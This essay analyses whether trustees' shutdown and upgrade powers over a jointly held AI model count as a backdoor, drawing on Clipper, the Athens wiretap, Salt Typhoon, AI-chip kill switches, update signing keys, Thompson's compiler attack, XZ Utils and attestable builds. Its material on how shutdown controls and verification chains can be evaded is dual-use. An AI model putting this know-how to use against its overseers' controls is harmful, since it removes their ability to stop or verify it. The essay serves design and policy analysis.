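To reassure the public, the government invited outside experts to examine Skipjack under security restrictions. Five accepted, and they reported their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They met twice that summer, received a full description of the cipher from its designer and ran tests on an NSA supercomputer. Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, then the standard cipher, so trying every key would take 2²⁴ times as much work. If computing costs halved every 18 months, it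 would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for this attack on Skipjack to become as cheap as the same attack on DES was then. The reviewers also saw no significant risk of a shortcut, and concluded that the cipher would be just as strong if its design were public.

The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of effort, so they concentrated on the NSA's own design and testing process and added some tests of their own. They left the escrow system, which was the extra door, for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. Their published conclusions therefore covered only the encryption algorithm.

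They also explained why Skipjack had to stay secret. If the design were public, someone could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but sent a useless field, and so get strong encryption without police access. Secrecy kept users from bypassing the override but did not make their calls more secure.

In 1994 Blaze showed that, despite the secrecy, a user could send a field that the receiving chip accepted as valid but that was useless to police. He found this by experimenting with a card containing a related chip, which the NSA had lent him, agreeing that he could publish what he found. He also noticed that the field's structure or encryption apparently did not exactly match the public documents.

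NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that Blaze's methods did not let anyone read other people's messages and were too slow for live phone calls. It added that government researchers had already known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. That may have been a reasonable compromise, but people who had read only the published standard would not have known about it.

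Clipper only partly supports the critics' argument. The extra mechanism contained a serious weakness, as Vagle and Blaze's argument would suggest, but the weakness kept the police out rather than letting criminals in. For A and B, the comparable failure would be a shutdown order that the code fails to carry out, which could be just as harmful if the trustees are relying on it.

Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even if the mechanism had been sound. The government would have had to protect a growing database of keys that was very attractive to eavesdroppers. Buyers would also have had to pay for special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free.

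The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. A week later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had an attack on a variant of the cipher, described in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998). The attack did not break Skipjack itself, so it did not contradict the 1993 reviewers, but it shows how quickly new people start analyzing a design once it is public.

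### Wiretapping functions in the wrong hands

Two later cases come much closer to what the critics fear. Vodafone Greece's telephone switches had a lawful-intercept function, which lets an operator copy calls for the police. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used it to listen to the mobile phones of about 100 senior Greek officials. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), the targets included the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, activists and journalists, and investigators found the intruders' software on four switches.

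Ericsson made the switches and installed the basic parts of the intercept function in advance. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Schneier (2006) in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate it. Both companies said Vodafone had not done so, but the intruders switched the function on with their own software.

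The intruders needed about 6,500 lines of code in a specialist programming language, according to The Register (2007). Vodafone found out only because it asked Ericsson to investigate why text messages were failing to arrive. Vodafone then erased important logs and the intruders' software, which made it harder to find out who was responsible. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million. Spinellis, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, said that proper logging and procedures were severely lacking.

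The Athens case is strong evidence that a built-in access function can help outsiders, even if the operator says it never activated the function. It is weaker evidence that such a function lets them in, because people who could install their own software on the switches had already broken in. The function saved them from having to write a wiretapping system from scratch.

An enclave would make part of this attack harder, because adding 6,500 lines would change the measurement the next time the code loaded. But an intruder who took control of the running program through some other flaw might be able to jump straight to the upgrade routine, and the measurement would not reveal this.

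The other case is Salt Typhoon, the security industry's name for a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several companies' networks. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. The FBI (2025) repeated these findings in an April notice that used the name Salt Typhoon.

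Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers had reached at least nine US telecom firms and the systems those firms use to handle legal access requests. Fortune (2024) wrote that the information the hackers targeted suggested they were interested in programmes under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers the surveillance of foreign agents. At the time, nobody knew the full extent of the operation or whether the hackers still had access.

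In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners in several countries issued a joint advisory about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who maintain long-term access to networks around the world. The advisory is based on investigations up to July and describes activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) cites FBI figures of more than 200 US companies targeted and activity across 80 countries.

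The official statements from November 2024 and April 2025 establish that the hackers copied information connected with court orders, but not that they used the wiretapping systems to listen to anyone or got in through those systems. So Salt Typhoon supports the warning about concentrated targets better than the one about complexity. A foreign intelligence service would want to know whom the FBI is watching, even if it never heard a call. Abelson and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Chinese agents hacked Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for the same reason.

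A spy would want the key to the weights, and the upgrade gives a spy a new way to get it. The trustees' powers don't create a list of people under surveillance. If the enclave records each use of those powers in a transparency log, that record is already public and nobody would have to steal it.

### Whose intentions the override defeats

Schneier's remaining premise is that an access mechanism works "despite the intentions of the data owner". This is true of police access to a suspect's phone, but not obviously of a jointly owned model. A and B asked for the trustees and approved the rules. When the trustees act after 30 days of silence, they are doing what both owners intended when they signed the agreement.

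Abelson and colleagues define exceptional access similarly. They take the phrase from a 1996 US National Academy of Sciences report, where it refers to a situation outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction". A and B put the upgrade inside those bounds. But the patient records belong to neither of them, and Schneier's premise still holds for a hospital that never agreed to the upgrade.

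### What publication changes

Vagle and Blaze are right that publishing a design does not make it secure. In 2010 an IBM researcher pointed out that a Cisco design for lawful interception on the internet was insecure. By then, according to Abelson and colleagues, the design had been public for several years, and several European operators had built insecure versions of it.

But the Cisco case also shows a benefit of publication, since an outsider could find the problem and warn people. In Athens, the first sign of trouble was a batch of undelivered text messages. Comey's claim that a transparent door is less likely to hide a flaw is therefore plausible as a claim about likelihood, provided someone inspects the door.

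Skeptical made a broader case for front doors in a comment on Schneier's 2015 post. People can debate an announced mechanism and object to it before anyone uses it. Its designers can limit the damage from a failure, make failures noticeable and let others verify the repairs. Skeptical also argued that governments without front doors will look harder for back doors and have a reason to keep quiet about the ones they find.

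Clipper's history supports the point about objections. Because the government announced the scheme, critics could attack it, Blaze could study it, and customers could decline to buy it. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product based on it. The chip would probably have failed anyway because of its cost, but customers could not have refused a mechanism they didn't know about. Comey's proposal would have left less room for refusal, because if the law required every provider to build a front door, people could complain but could not switch to a provider without one.

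In the two-organisation example, disclosure lets the hospital read about the upgrade and keep its patient records out of the model. It also lets a researcher notice that the code accepts three signatures from the same trustee. A and B can then approve a corrected version, and anyone can compile it and check that the enclave is running it.

Even if publication did nothing for security, the critics' conclusion would not follow, because two things can carry the same risk and still differ in kind. A householder may leave a spare key with a neighbour, and a burglar may secretly have one copied. A thief who gets hold of either key can open the front door. But the householder knows about the neighbour's key, chose who holds it and can ask for it back.

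The comparison also shows where Vagle and Blaze are right. An insurer who wants to know how many keys a thief could get should count both. Similarly, someone estimating the chance that the weights will leak should count the trustees' keys, even if A and B have disclosed the upgrade prominently. If that chance seems too high, A and B could remove the upgrade and keep the shutdown, which needs little extra code and gives a thief little of value. But if B then disappeared, nobody might ever be able to use the model again.

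## Whether the parties' consent settles the matter

A and B accepted the risk of extra keys when they approved the trustees' powers. If they knew what they were approving, it seems odd to say that the trustees have a backdoor into the model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A backdoor wrongs people by giving someone access that they did not grant.
2. A party that could read the override clause, and could have refused to join, grants that access by joining.
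3. The clause is therefore not a backdoor to that party.

The conclusion applies to one party at a time, as Thomas and Francillon's definition does, but it depends on what the party has agreed to, not what it expects. For example, a hospital that already uses the model may read that A and B are about to add an upgrade clause. The hospital then expects the upgrade but hasn't agreed to it.

In *Backdoor: A Technical Definition*, the security researcher Jonathan Zdziarski (2017) argues that a mechanism is a backdoor only if it meets all three of these conditions: it runs without the consent of the computer's owner, it subverts the purposes its maker disclosed to the owner, and it is controlled by an undisclosed party. The 30-day upgrade fails at least two of them, because A and B know its purpose and the trustees' names.

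On this test, a mechanism can fall outside the definition of a backdoor even if nobody consented to it. Zdziarski imagines a government that forces manufacturers to install surveillance software through updates and tells every customer about it. He would not call this a backdoor, but he thinks it is "much worse than a backdoor". So consent matters less to whether a mechanism is a backdoor than to whether the access wrongs anyone, which is the subject of the argument's opening premise.

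Zdziarski also doesn't count consent that is forced or that cannot be withdrawn, as with a service the owner can't turn off. By that standard A and B never consented to the upgrade, since neither can cancel it alone. This seems too strict for joint control, which consists of commitments that neither side can drop alone. If A could cancel the two-signature rule whenever it liked, the rule would give B no protection. A more reasonable test is whether the people who granted a power can withdraw it together. A and B could add a rule that removes the trustees once both organisations sign.

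### People who never agreed

The hospital's patients did not consent, even if A and B fully did. Zdziarski's test largely leaves them out because it covers only the computer's owner, whom he defines as anyone entitled and authorised to control access to it. That definition works for a laptop that an employer lends to its staff. In the two-organisation system, however, the patients have a great deal to lose but no control over access.

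A defender of the consent argument can reply that it was never meant to cover the hospital or its patients. A and B's approval removes only their own grounds for complaint, and the hospital can give or refuse its own approval. This reply works well for the hospital but less well for patients, who usually leave such choices to the hospital, much as they let it choose a laboratory for their blood tests. The hospital's authority to choose for them comes from its duty to look after them, so it has to judge whether the upgrade is safe enough for their records, and A and B's approval is hardly relevant to that.

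Another reply is that no emergency power could exist if everyone it affected had to agree. People who live near a chemical plant don't vote on its shutdown procedure, though most would want it to have one. This is convincing for the trustees' shutdown power, which may inconvenience the hospital but doesn't expose its records. It is much less convincing for the upgrade, which could expose them. The hospital might reasonably want to be asked before anyone gets that power.

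### A switch that the buyer cannot remove

A dispute about AI chips tests whether consent at the time of purchase is enough. In the summer of 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia was under pressure from the Chinese and US governments. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, which relies on a New York Times report, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip for Chinese data centres. China suspected that the chip contained a hidden switch. US lawmakers wanted AI chips to carry controls against smuggling, and some people in Washington were proposing a disclosed switch.

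Nvidia rejected both that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips have no such mechanisms and should not have them. It objected to controls that could disable a chip remotely "without user knowledge and consent". That objection alone would not rule out a switch that the seller disclosed and the buyer accepted. But Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, whose access mechanism was public, as an example of everything wrong with built-in backdoors, so it plainly objected to more than secrecy.

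The rest of Nvidia's objection is about control. People had compared a chip's kill switch to the features that let owners find or wipe their phones remotely. Nvidia answered that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". In its view, a hardwired switch would be a permanent flaw that users could do nothing about, like a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealership keeps.

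File relay, an Apple service that Zdziarski examined, supports this distinction. It ran constantly on millions of iPhones and iPads and could bypass the encryption on a user's backups. Apple said it was for diagnostics, but the other diagnostic services that Zdziarski knew of ran only on demand and with the user's consent. After he made file relay public, users could learn about it but still could not turn it off. Apple later disabled it.

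Neither of the trustees' powers would pass Nvidia's test, because they aren't optional and neither A nor B controls them. But a control is often useless if the party it restrains can remove it. A smuggler would turn off a tracker, and an organisation that wanted to keep running a dangerous model would turn off the trustees' shutdown path. Nvidia's statement doesn't cover buyers who want a control that they can't remove. A and B want one because each wants to be sure that the other can't remove it.

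The buyer is not always the person at risk, either. Nvidia points out that its chips are in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, so a kill switch could harm patients and passengers. This qualifies the earlier point about the trustees' shutdown power, which is mild only if people can manage without the system being turned off.

Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since controls of this kind could add costs and put off foreign customers. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the company's weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion in China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. She adds that in 2025 Nvidia led lobbying against another bill, which would have given American firms first claim on AI chips. None of this makes Nvidia's distinction wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim that hardwired controls are *always*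 a bad idea.

### Disclosure by statute

A law is about as public as disclosure can be. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have had the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips before they were exported. According to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a copy of the bill in a database of AI policy, the department would also have had to assess further mechanisms within a year of the law's passage, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. It would then have had two more years to require any it found appropriate. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, critics pointed out that such a mechanism could slow a chip down or act as a kill switch.

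The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved a narrower version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea (2026) described it as light regulation that did not force companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said the text included a rule to ensure that required mechanisms would not affect how a chip functions.

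The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, goes further in *The Chip Security Act*, claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from construing the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Under that clause, a manufacturer could still choose to include a kill switch, and another law could still require one.

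The Action Fund also explains how a location check could work without a switch. A computer in a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and the method can place it to within about 50 miles. The Action Fund argues that this is not a backdoor, because the software would be transparent and under the chip owner's control, and it quotes Nvidia's sentence about user-controlled software features in support. But it leaves out the sentence's first word, "optional". A location check required by statute isn't optional, and if owners could switch it off, they could hide smuggled chips.

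*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, November 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act. Eastland writes that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the Act in the final version, and that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had given it. She writes that exported chips would need either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

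If the bill passes, every buyer will be able to find out about the requirement. American voters will have consented to it indirectly, as people do with laws, but a data centre operator in Malaysia will have had no vote and can only decide whether to buy the chips.

### Agreeing because the alternative is worse

How much that decision means depends on what else the data centre could do. Nvidia's tracking software shows how a choice can become less free without a change to the code. Nvidia launched the software in late 2025, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes it as open source and fully auditable. Customers installed it themselves, and it could report a chip's location but not disable the chip. Operators could also decline to use it, so Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling.

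By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol in the tracking programme, Fleet Intelligence, to become official Nvidia partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, partners get preferred access to scarce chips, and the programme remained voluntary for everyone else. Soon afterwards Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the programme already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia had not said what would happen to companies that did not comply.

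A customer who installed the software in 2025 chose to do so, and one who enrolled for partner status agreed to an exchange, though perhaps on harsh terms. It's less clear whether a company freely consents when it enrols because it cannot stay in business without Nvidia's chips.

Sellers may set conditions, and an unattractive choice is still a choice, but consent means less when refusing would leave the buyer with nothing. A cloud company that turned down partner status in November could still buy chips, though perhaps later than its competitors. If a law required tracking in every advanced American chip, a company that refused would have to do without any of them, so its signature would show little more than that it needed the chips.

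This doesn't make compulsory tracking a backdoor. Governments impose many things without individual consent, such as taxes and building inspections, and defend them on other grounds. But because the people subject to such a control haven't agreed to it, whoever imposes it has to defend it on its merits, for example by showing that it catches smugglers and reveals only a location.

The same goes for A and B if they are unequal. Suppose B is a small laboratory that needs A's money, and A picks all five trustees. B reads every line of the code and signs. Its signature proves that it knew about the trustees, but is almost no evidence of whether the arrangement is fair.

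### Public code that nobody read

The consent argument assumes only that a party *could* read the clause. Most people who depend on software never read its code, and many couldn't if they tried.

A hospital can be to blame for being surprised by the override without having agreed to it, just as someone who carelessly leaves a window open hasn't invited a burglar in. This is true even if the hospital had the code and enough money to hire an expert, and even though courts generally hold people to contracts they signed without reading.

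Zdziarski puts the burden of disclosure on the manufacturer. His example is a secure phone that contained the Clipper chip but whose manual mentioned neither surveillance nor any government agency. Newspapers had covered the chip widely, but he didn't count that as disclosure because it hadn't come from the phone's manufacturer. Source code in a public repository is a harder case because it does come from the developers, though it reaches programmers much more easily than hospital administrators.

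A and B could easily avoid the problem by putting a sentence like this in the hospital's contract: "If either organisation is silent for 30 days, three of these five people may replace the software, including the rules that protect your records." The words after "including" matter most because they state the consequence, which the Contec monitor's manual apparently left out. A hospital that signs this contract can hardly claim that the upgrade surprised it, even if nobody there ever looks at the code.

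### Consent to code that does not exist yet

Even if the hospital understood the sentence, had other services to choose from, and signed, it doesn't know what the trustees will install.

The shutdown path raises no such difficulty, because it is a bounded override. Its list of actions has one item, and the hospital can decide in advance whether it could cope. The upgrade has no list. If C is today's code, let R(C) be everything the system can do while C is running. A careful reader of C can, at least in principle, work out R(C), and the shutdown is part of it. But the trustees can replace C with any program that three of them will sign. If C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on are the programs they might sign, then what the system may eventually do is

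R(C) ∪ R(C₁) ∪ R(C₂) ∪ R(C₃) ∪ …

where ∪ means that everything in any of the sets counts. The only limits on this larger set are what the hardware can do and what the trustees are willing to sign. An audit of C covers only the first term.

After B has been silent for a month, the trustees might approve any of three programs. The first fixes a security fault and changes nothing else. The second fixes the same fault but also keeps a copy of every patient record the hospital sends. The third encrypts the weights so that the trustees can decrypt them, and sends the trustees a copy. The current code would treat all three the same, because it checks only the silence and the signatures.

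| What A may want to know before it signs | Shutdown | 30-day upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act? | Any three of the five trustees | Any three of the five trustees |
| When? | At any time | After 30 days of silence from one organisation |
| What can they do? | Stop the model | Run any program with the weights |
| What is the worst result for A? | It cannot use the model | Someone else has the weights |
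| How much of this does today's code reveal? | All of it | Who and when, but not what the new program will do |

People agree to open-ended powers, often sensibly. A patient may authorise a relative to make medical decisions if the patient falls unconscious, without knowing what those decisions will be. Shareholders let directors run a company. The consent in these cases is real, but it is limited to a particular person and purpose. The relative, for example, may choose between treatments but may not sell the patient's house.

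A and B's consent to the upgrade clause doesn't cover everything the clause makes possible. They agreed to it so that trustworthy people could repair the model if one organisation disappeared. The code can check who signs an upgrade, but not why. If the trustees used an upgrade to take the weights for themselves, every check would succeed, even though A and B never agreed to that.

Zdziarski takes a similar view of software updates. A user who turns them on agrees to let the manufacturer install code, but only for purposes it has disclosed. If the purpose changes, the manufacturer has to tell the user before the update. He also says that an update service becomes a backdoor if a government secretly takes control of it, for instance through a secret court order. By this test, the trustees' upgrade would be a backdoor if a foreign intelligence service was secretly directing them, but not if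 they stole the weights for themselves, because the people in control would still be the ones A and B had named. This is a strange result, since the enclave's code and measurement would be the same in both cases and A would object equally to both.

Designers can reduce the problem by dividing the code. A small fixed program could hold the key to the weights and enforce the two-signature rule, while the trustees could replace only the rest, such as the part that runs tests. An upgrade would then be more like a bounded override, and A could work out the worst result in advance. But nobody could repair a fault in the fixed program. Making more of the code replaceable would let the trustees fix more faults, but A would then know less about what it had agreed to.

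The Chip Security Act began with a similar mixture. Its location check was a bounded requirement that a buyer could evaluate, but the clause on further mechanisms let officials add requirements later for any national security or foreign policy aim the Commerce Secretary thought appropriate. The March 2026 text still called for a study of future enhancements, according to FDD Action, but the rule against affecting a chip's functions limited what those enhancements could do.

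### The keys behind ordinary updates

Almost everyone with a computer has already accepted an upgrade power. Leif Ryge made this point in *Most software already has a "golden key" backdoor* (Ars Technica, February 2016). Two years earlier, the Washington Post's editorial board had suggested that Apple and Google invent a "secure golden key" to use only when a court approved a search warrant, and many people ridiculed the idea. Ryge argued that the key already existed, because nearly all software with an update function trusts whoever holds its signing key.

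To abuse a software update system, an attacker needs a way to send the victim an update and a signature that the victim's software will accept. The fake update then has all the power of the program it replaces. If that program is the operating system, the attacker can read any file, copy encryption keys and listen through the microphone. The attacker may send the update to only one person, so anyone else is unlikely to notice.

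Ryge checked his own computer, which ran the operating system Debian, and found that it trusted nine keys. Any one of them was enough. If a thief again has a 1% chance of getting each key in a year, the chance of getting at least one of the nine is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%

On the same assumptions, the chance of getting three of the trustees' five keys was about 0.001%. The 1% figure is invented, but the comparison shows that the risk depends heavily on whether a system needs any one key or several at once. Ryge added that several keys are little better than one if the same company holds them all.

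Ryge was writing during the FBI's dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone. The FBI wanted Apple to sign an update that would disable a feature that erased the phone's data after too many wrong PIN guesses. Apple said this would force it to build a backdoor. Ryge replied that the FBI could pay anyone to write the software, but only Apple could sign it. In his view, the FBI was demanding that Apple use a backdoor it already had.

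Ryge expected the objection that an update system cannot be a backdoor because nobody hides it. He answered that Apple itself had used the word, and that the FBI was demanding exactly this use of the signing key. That doesn't settle much, since Apple was calling the new software a backdoor, not its update system in general. Zdziarski, writing at about the same time, took the opposite view and faulted one older definition of a backdoor for being so broad that it could include ordinary update systems.

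Zdziarski makes the better case about what "backdoor" should mean. If every update system is a backdoor, the word no longer distinguishes a phone that installs security fixes from a router that lets in anyone who knows a secret phrase. But Ryge is right that people who turn on automatic updates to get repairs also give a company the technical means to do almost anything to their machines. According to *Leif's important piece on update golden keys*, on the tor-dev mailing list, developers of the Tor anonymity network discussed the issues in Ryge's article several times that day as a threat they had to take more seriously.

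The 30-day upgrade looks cautious compared with the update system on a typical laptop, because it needs three people and a month of silence. The trustees also couldn't secretly give the hospital a special version, as long as the hospital checks the measurement against a public list. This suggests that anyone who calls the upgrade a backdoor because of what the trustees might install should say the same about their phone's update system. It doesn't prove that the upgrade is safe enough for the weights of a powerful model.

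### Owner powers in token contracts

Token contracts, which are blockchain programs that record who owns units of a digital asset, come close to a natural experiment on disclosure. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) explains that once a contract is on the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can read its compiled code and nobody can change it. The chain also records each use of the contract, including the function called, the input and the time. Any special power the contract gives its owner is therefore visible before anyone buys a token.

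Researchers still call some of these powers backdoors. The title of Ma, Ren and colleagues' 2023 study *Pied-Piper* refers to "backdoor threats" in Ethereum tokens. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (2024), which cites that study, uses a milder term in its title. *To Healthier Ethereum* (2023), a catalogue of weaknesses in such contracts, defines a backdoor threat as hidden code or functions that developers insert to get around normal access controls. Its example is a developer who calls such a function to steal what other people have deposited, a fraud known as a "rug pull".

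Because the code is public, "hidden" in this catalogue can only sensibly mean hard to notice. The chain stores the code as bytecode, a long string of machine instructions that few buyers will ever decode. Someone who buys a token without noticing that the contract's owner can take it back has not agreed to that power, even though they could have found out about it.

These contracts also show that a bounded override can be terrible. A token's contract might let the owner move any holder's balance to another account. If that is the only special action and nobody can add others, a reader can know for certain that the worst result is the owner taking everything. A fixed list of special actions makes informed consent possible, but people still have to look at what is on it. A and B's shutdown path is easy to accept because it is both bounded and mild.

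In some upgradeable smart contracts, the code that holders use never changes, but it passes each request to a second contract, which the owner can replace. A buyer who reads the code today can verify that the owner has this power, but little else. In the two-organisation system, A is in the same position with the 30-day upgrade.

### Time to leave before the change

Even if nobody can know in advance what the new code will do, the parties can insist on seeing it before it runs. Today's code could release the key only after the trustees have published the new source and its measurement and a set number of days has passed. Anyone who disliked the new version could leave during that time, so each party could refuse any version instead of agreeing to all of them at the start.

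The wait has to be long enough for people to use it. A party must notice the announcement, have someone examine the code, and then move its work elsewhere:

wait ≥ time to notice + time to examine + time to leave

If the hospital checks for announcements once a week, needs 10 days for a review, and needs 14 days to switch to another service, the wait should be at least 7 + 10 + 14 = 31 days. The 30 days of silence before the wait would bring the total time for a repair to about two months.

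That is a long time to run a model with a known fault, especially since the published repair may show attackers where the fault is. The trustees could instead use their other power to shut the model down at once and let the upgrade wait, provided that the code allows an upgraded version to start again afterwards. They could then act quickly only to stop the model, and any other change would have to wait. But a shutdown would leave the hospital without the model for a month or more, which may be unacceptable if doctors depend on it.

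Leaving protects people only if they can take out what they put in. The hospital can do so if the enclave deletes the hospital's records after each reply. Token holders can sell, but if an announcement frightens them all at once, the last to sell may get very little. A is in the worst position because it cannot take half of the model, and if it leaves, the weights remain in a system that the trustees are about to change. A delay mostly gives A warning of the change, unless the code also lets A cancel the upgrade during the wait.

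The delay may help B more than anyone, even though B is the party least likely to see the announcement. If B has only had a long technical failure, it may come back on day 45 and find an upgrade in progress. A sensible rule would let B stop the process with a signed message, because the trustees' authority came from B's absence. Without that rule, the upgrade would go ahead even if B had returned and objected, and A and B's original agreement would do little to justify it.

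The code must also protect the waiting period before an upgrade takes effect. If the trustees can shorten it in an emergency, they control how long it lasts. They could also wait the full period once to install code that has no waiting period, and then make the next change without notice. Reviewers of a new version therefore need to check whether it keeps the waiting period, as well as what it does with the weights. People who stay on after a change is announced may not have agreed to it, since some of them will never have seen the announcement.

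## What reproducible builds and attestation prove

A waiting period gives people time to read the trustees' new code, but this only helps if the enclave then runs that code. The evidence that it does is a chain of four links, from the source code to the relying party's decision.

| Link | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source to binary | This source, compiled with these tools, gives this binary | Whether the tools add anything of their own |
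| Binary to measurement | The chip loaded this binary | Files and settings that the program reads later |
| Measurement to signed report | Someone with a genuine chip's key signed this measurement | Whether the key is still only inside the chip |
| Report to decision | The measurement is on the relying party's list | Whether it deserves to be there |

Every check in the chain can pass even when the code is harmful, as with the faulty shutdown code that lets one trustee sign three times. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), which describes a build system from its authors' company, Confidential.ai, likewise says that the system proves where software came from, "not software intent".

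### From source to binary

Besides its source code, a binary depends on the libraries it uses, the compiler and its options, the build scripts and the operating system, according to Arko and Asad. An attacker who changes any of these other inputs can change the binary without changing the source.

This happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, whose network-management software many businesses and government agencies used. Attackers got into the company's build server and replaced a source file during compilation, as Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Attestable builds*. The repository stayed clean, so investigators found the change only by examining the build machines. Anyone who had compiled the clean source elsewhere with a reproducible build would have got a different binary from the one SolarWinds shipped, but customers of commercial software rarely have the source.

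Making a build reproducible can also take years. Compilers put timestamps and file paths into their output, and programs that run jobs in parallel may finish them in a different order each time. Debian's developers needed twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible system image. The share of Debian packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in 2023, and the remaining packages are probably the hardest to fix.

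Some build steps cannot be reproduced at all. For example, a manufacturer may sign a phone's boot loader partway through building the firmware, and common signature methods need a fresh random number each time, because a predictable one can reveal the private key. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) adds that whoever repeats a build needs the complete set of tools and about as much computing power as the original builder. These requirements are manageable for a short program that checks signatures, but harder to meet if the enclave also contains an operating system and the software that runs the model.

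### Thompson's compiler attack

A reproducible build gives no protection if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this problem famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, though Hugenroth and colleagues trace the idea to a 1974 US Air Force report. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker alters a compiler so that it recognises one target program, such as the one that checks passwords, and adds a secret way in whenever it compiles that program.
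2. The attacker also makes it recognise the compiler's own source, and add both alterations to any new compiler it produces.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, then removes the alterations from the source.

The compiler's published source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the infected binary gets another infected binary. In the two-organisation example, such a compiler could detect the routine that checks the trustees' signatures and make it accept a sixth key. A, B and every volunteer would compile the enclave source, get the same measurement and find nothing wrong.

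In 2005 David Wheeler proposed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, T, preferably from unrelated developers. Let C be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source, and X(s) the result of compiling s with compiler X. Assume that C normally reproduces itself exactly, so that C(s) = C. The tester computes

D₁ = T(s)

D₂ = D₁(s)

and compares D₂ with C. D₁ will look different from C, because T translates source into machine code in its own way. But if C is clean, D₁ and C are two translations of one program, so they must give the same output for the same input, and D₂ will equal C bit for bit. If C contains Thompson's alterations and T does not, D₂ will lack them and the comparison will fail.

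T can be slow and even contain other faults, as long as it doesn't make the same alterations as C. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the tester still has to find a suitable T and run everything on a trustworthy machine. Projects such as Bootstrappable Builds tackle the first problem by building modern compilers from as little ready-made binary code as possible. Wheeler's test also can't detect anything malicious in s itself, since both compilers would translate it faithfully.

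### XZ Utils: the wrong source

An attack discovered in 2024 needed no corrupted compiler. The attacker altered XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, in a way that could open up servers running OpenSSH, a program for remote login. People who turn such packages into binaries often start from a release archive that the maintainers assemble by hand. By custom, the archive includes some generated build scripts that are missing from the public repository. The attacker added a malicious script, build-to-host.m4, only to the archive, so someone who read every file in the repository would not have seen it.

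Rebuilding from the archive would not have exposed the attack, because every rebuilder would have started with the same malicious file. Exposing it would have required comparing the archive with the repository. A and B can avoid this problem by publishing the hash of the exact source their auditors read, including build scripts, and asking rebuilders to start from that source.

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that their method would have forced the XZ attacker to put the extra file in the repository. That seems right, but someone would still have had to notice it there. They concede elsewhere that malicious material in a repository is a separate problem, and give XZ as their example.

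### Compiling inside an enclave

Their method, the attestable build, is meant for software that is hard to rebuild identically. The compilation takes place in an enclave, and the chip certifies the result:

1. A build server starts a fresh enclave from a public image with a known measurement.
2. A small supervising program in the enclave opens a sandbox, a confined area for untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the repository, and the supervisor records its hash.
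4. The project's build scripts run in the sandbox and produce a binary.
5. The supervisor asks the chip to sign the enclave's measurement, the repository's hash and the binary's hash together.
6. The builder publishes this certificate with the binary and adds it to a transparency log.

The supervisor has to record the source hash before compilation because build scripts can run any code, including code that reports a false hash afterwards. It accepts one source hash and refuses any later change. It can safely take the binary's hash from the sandbox, since users will compare that hash with the file they receive.

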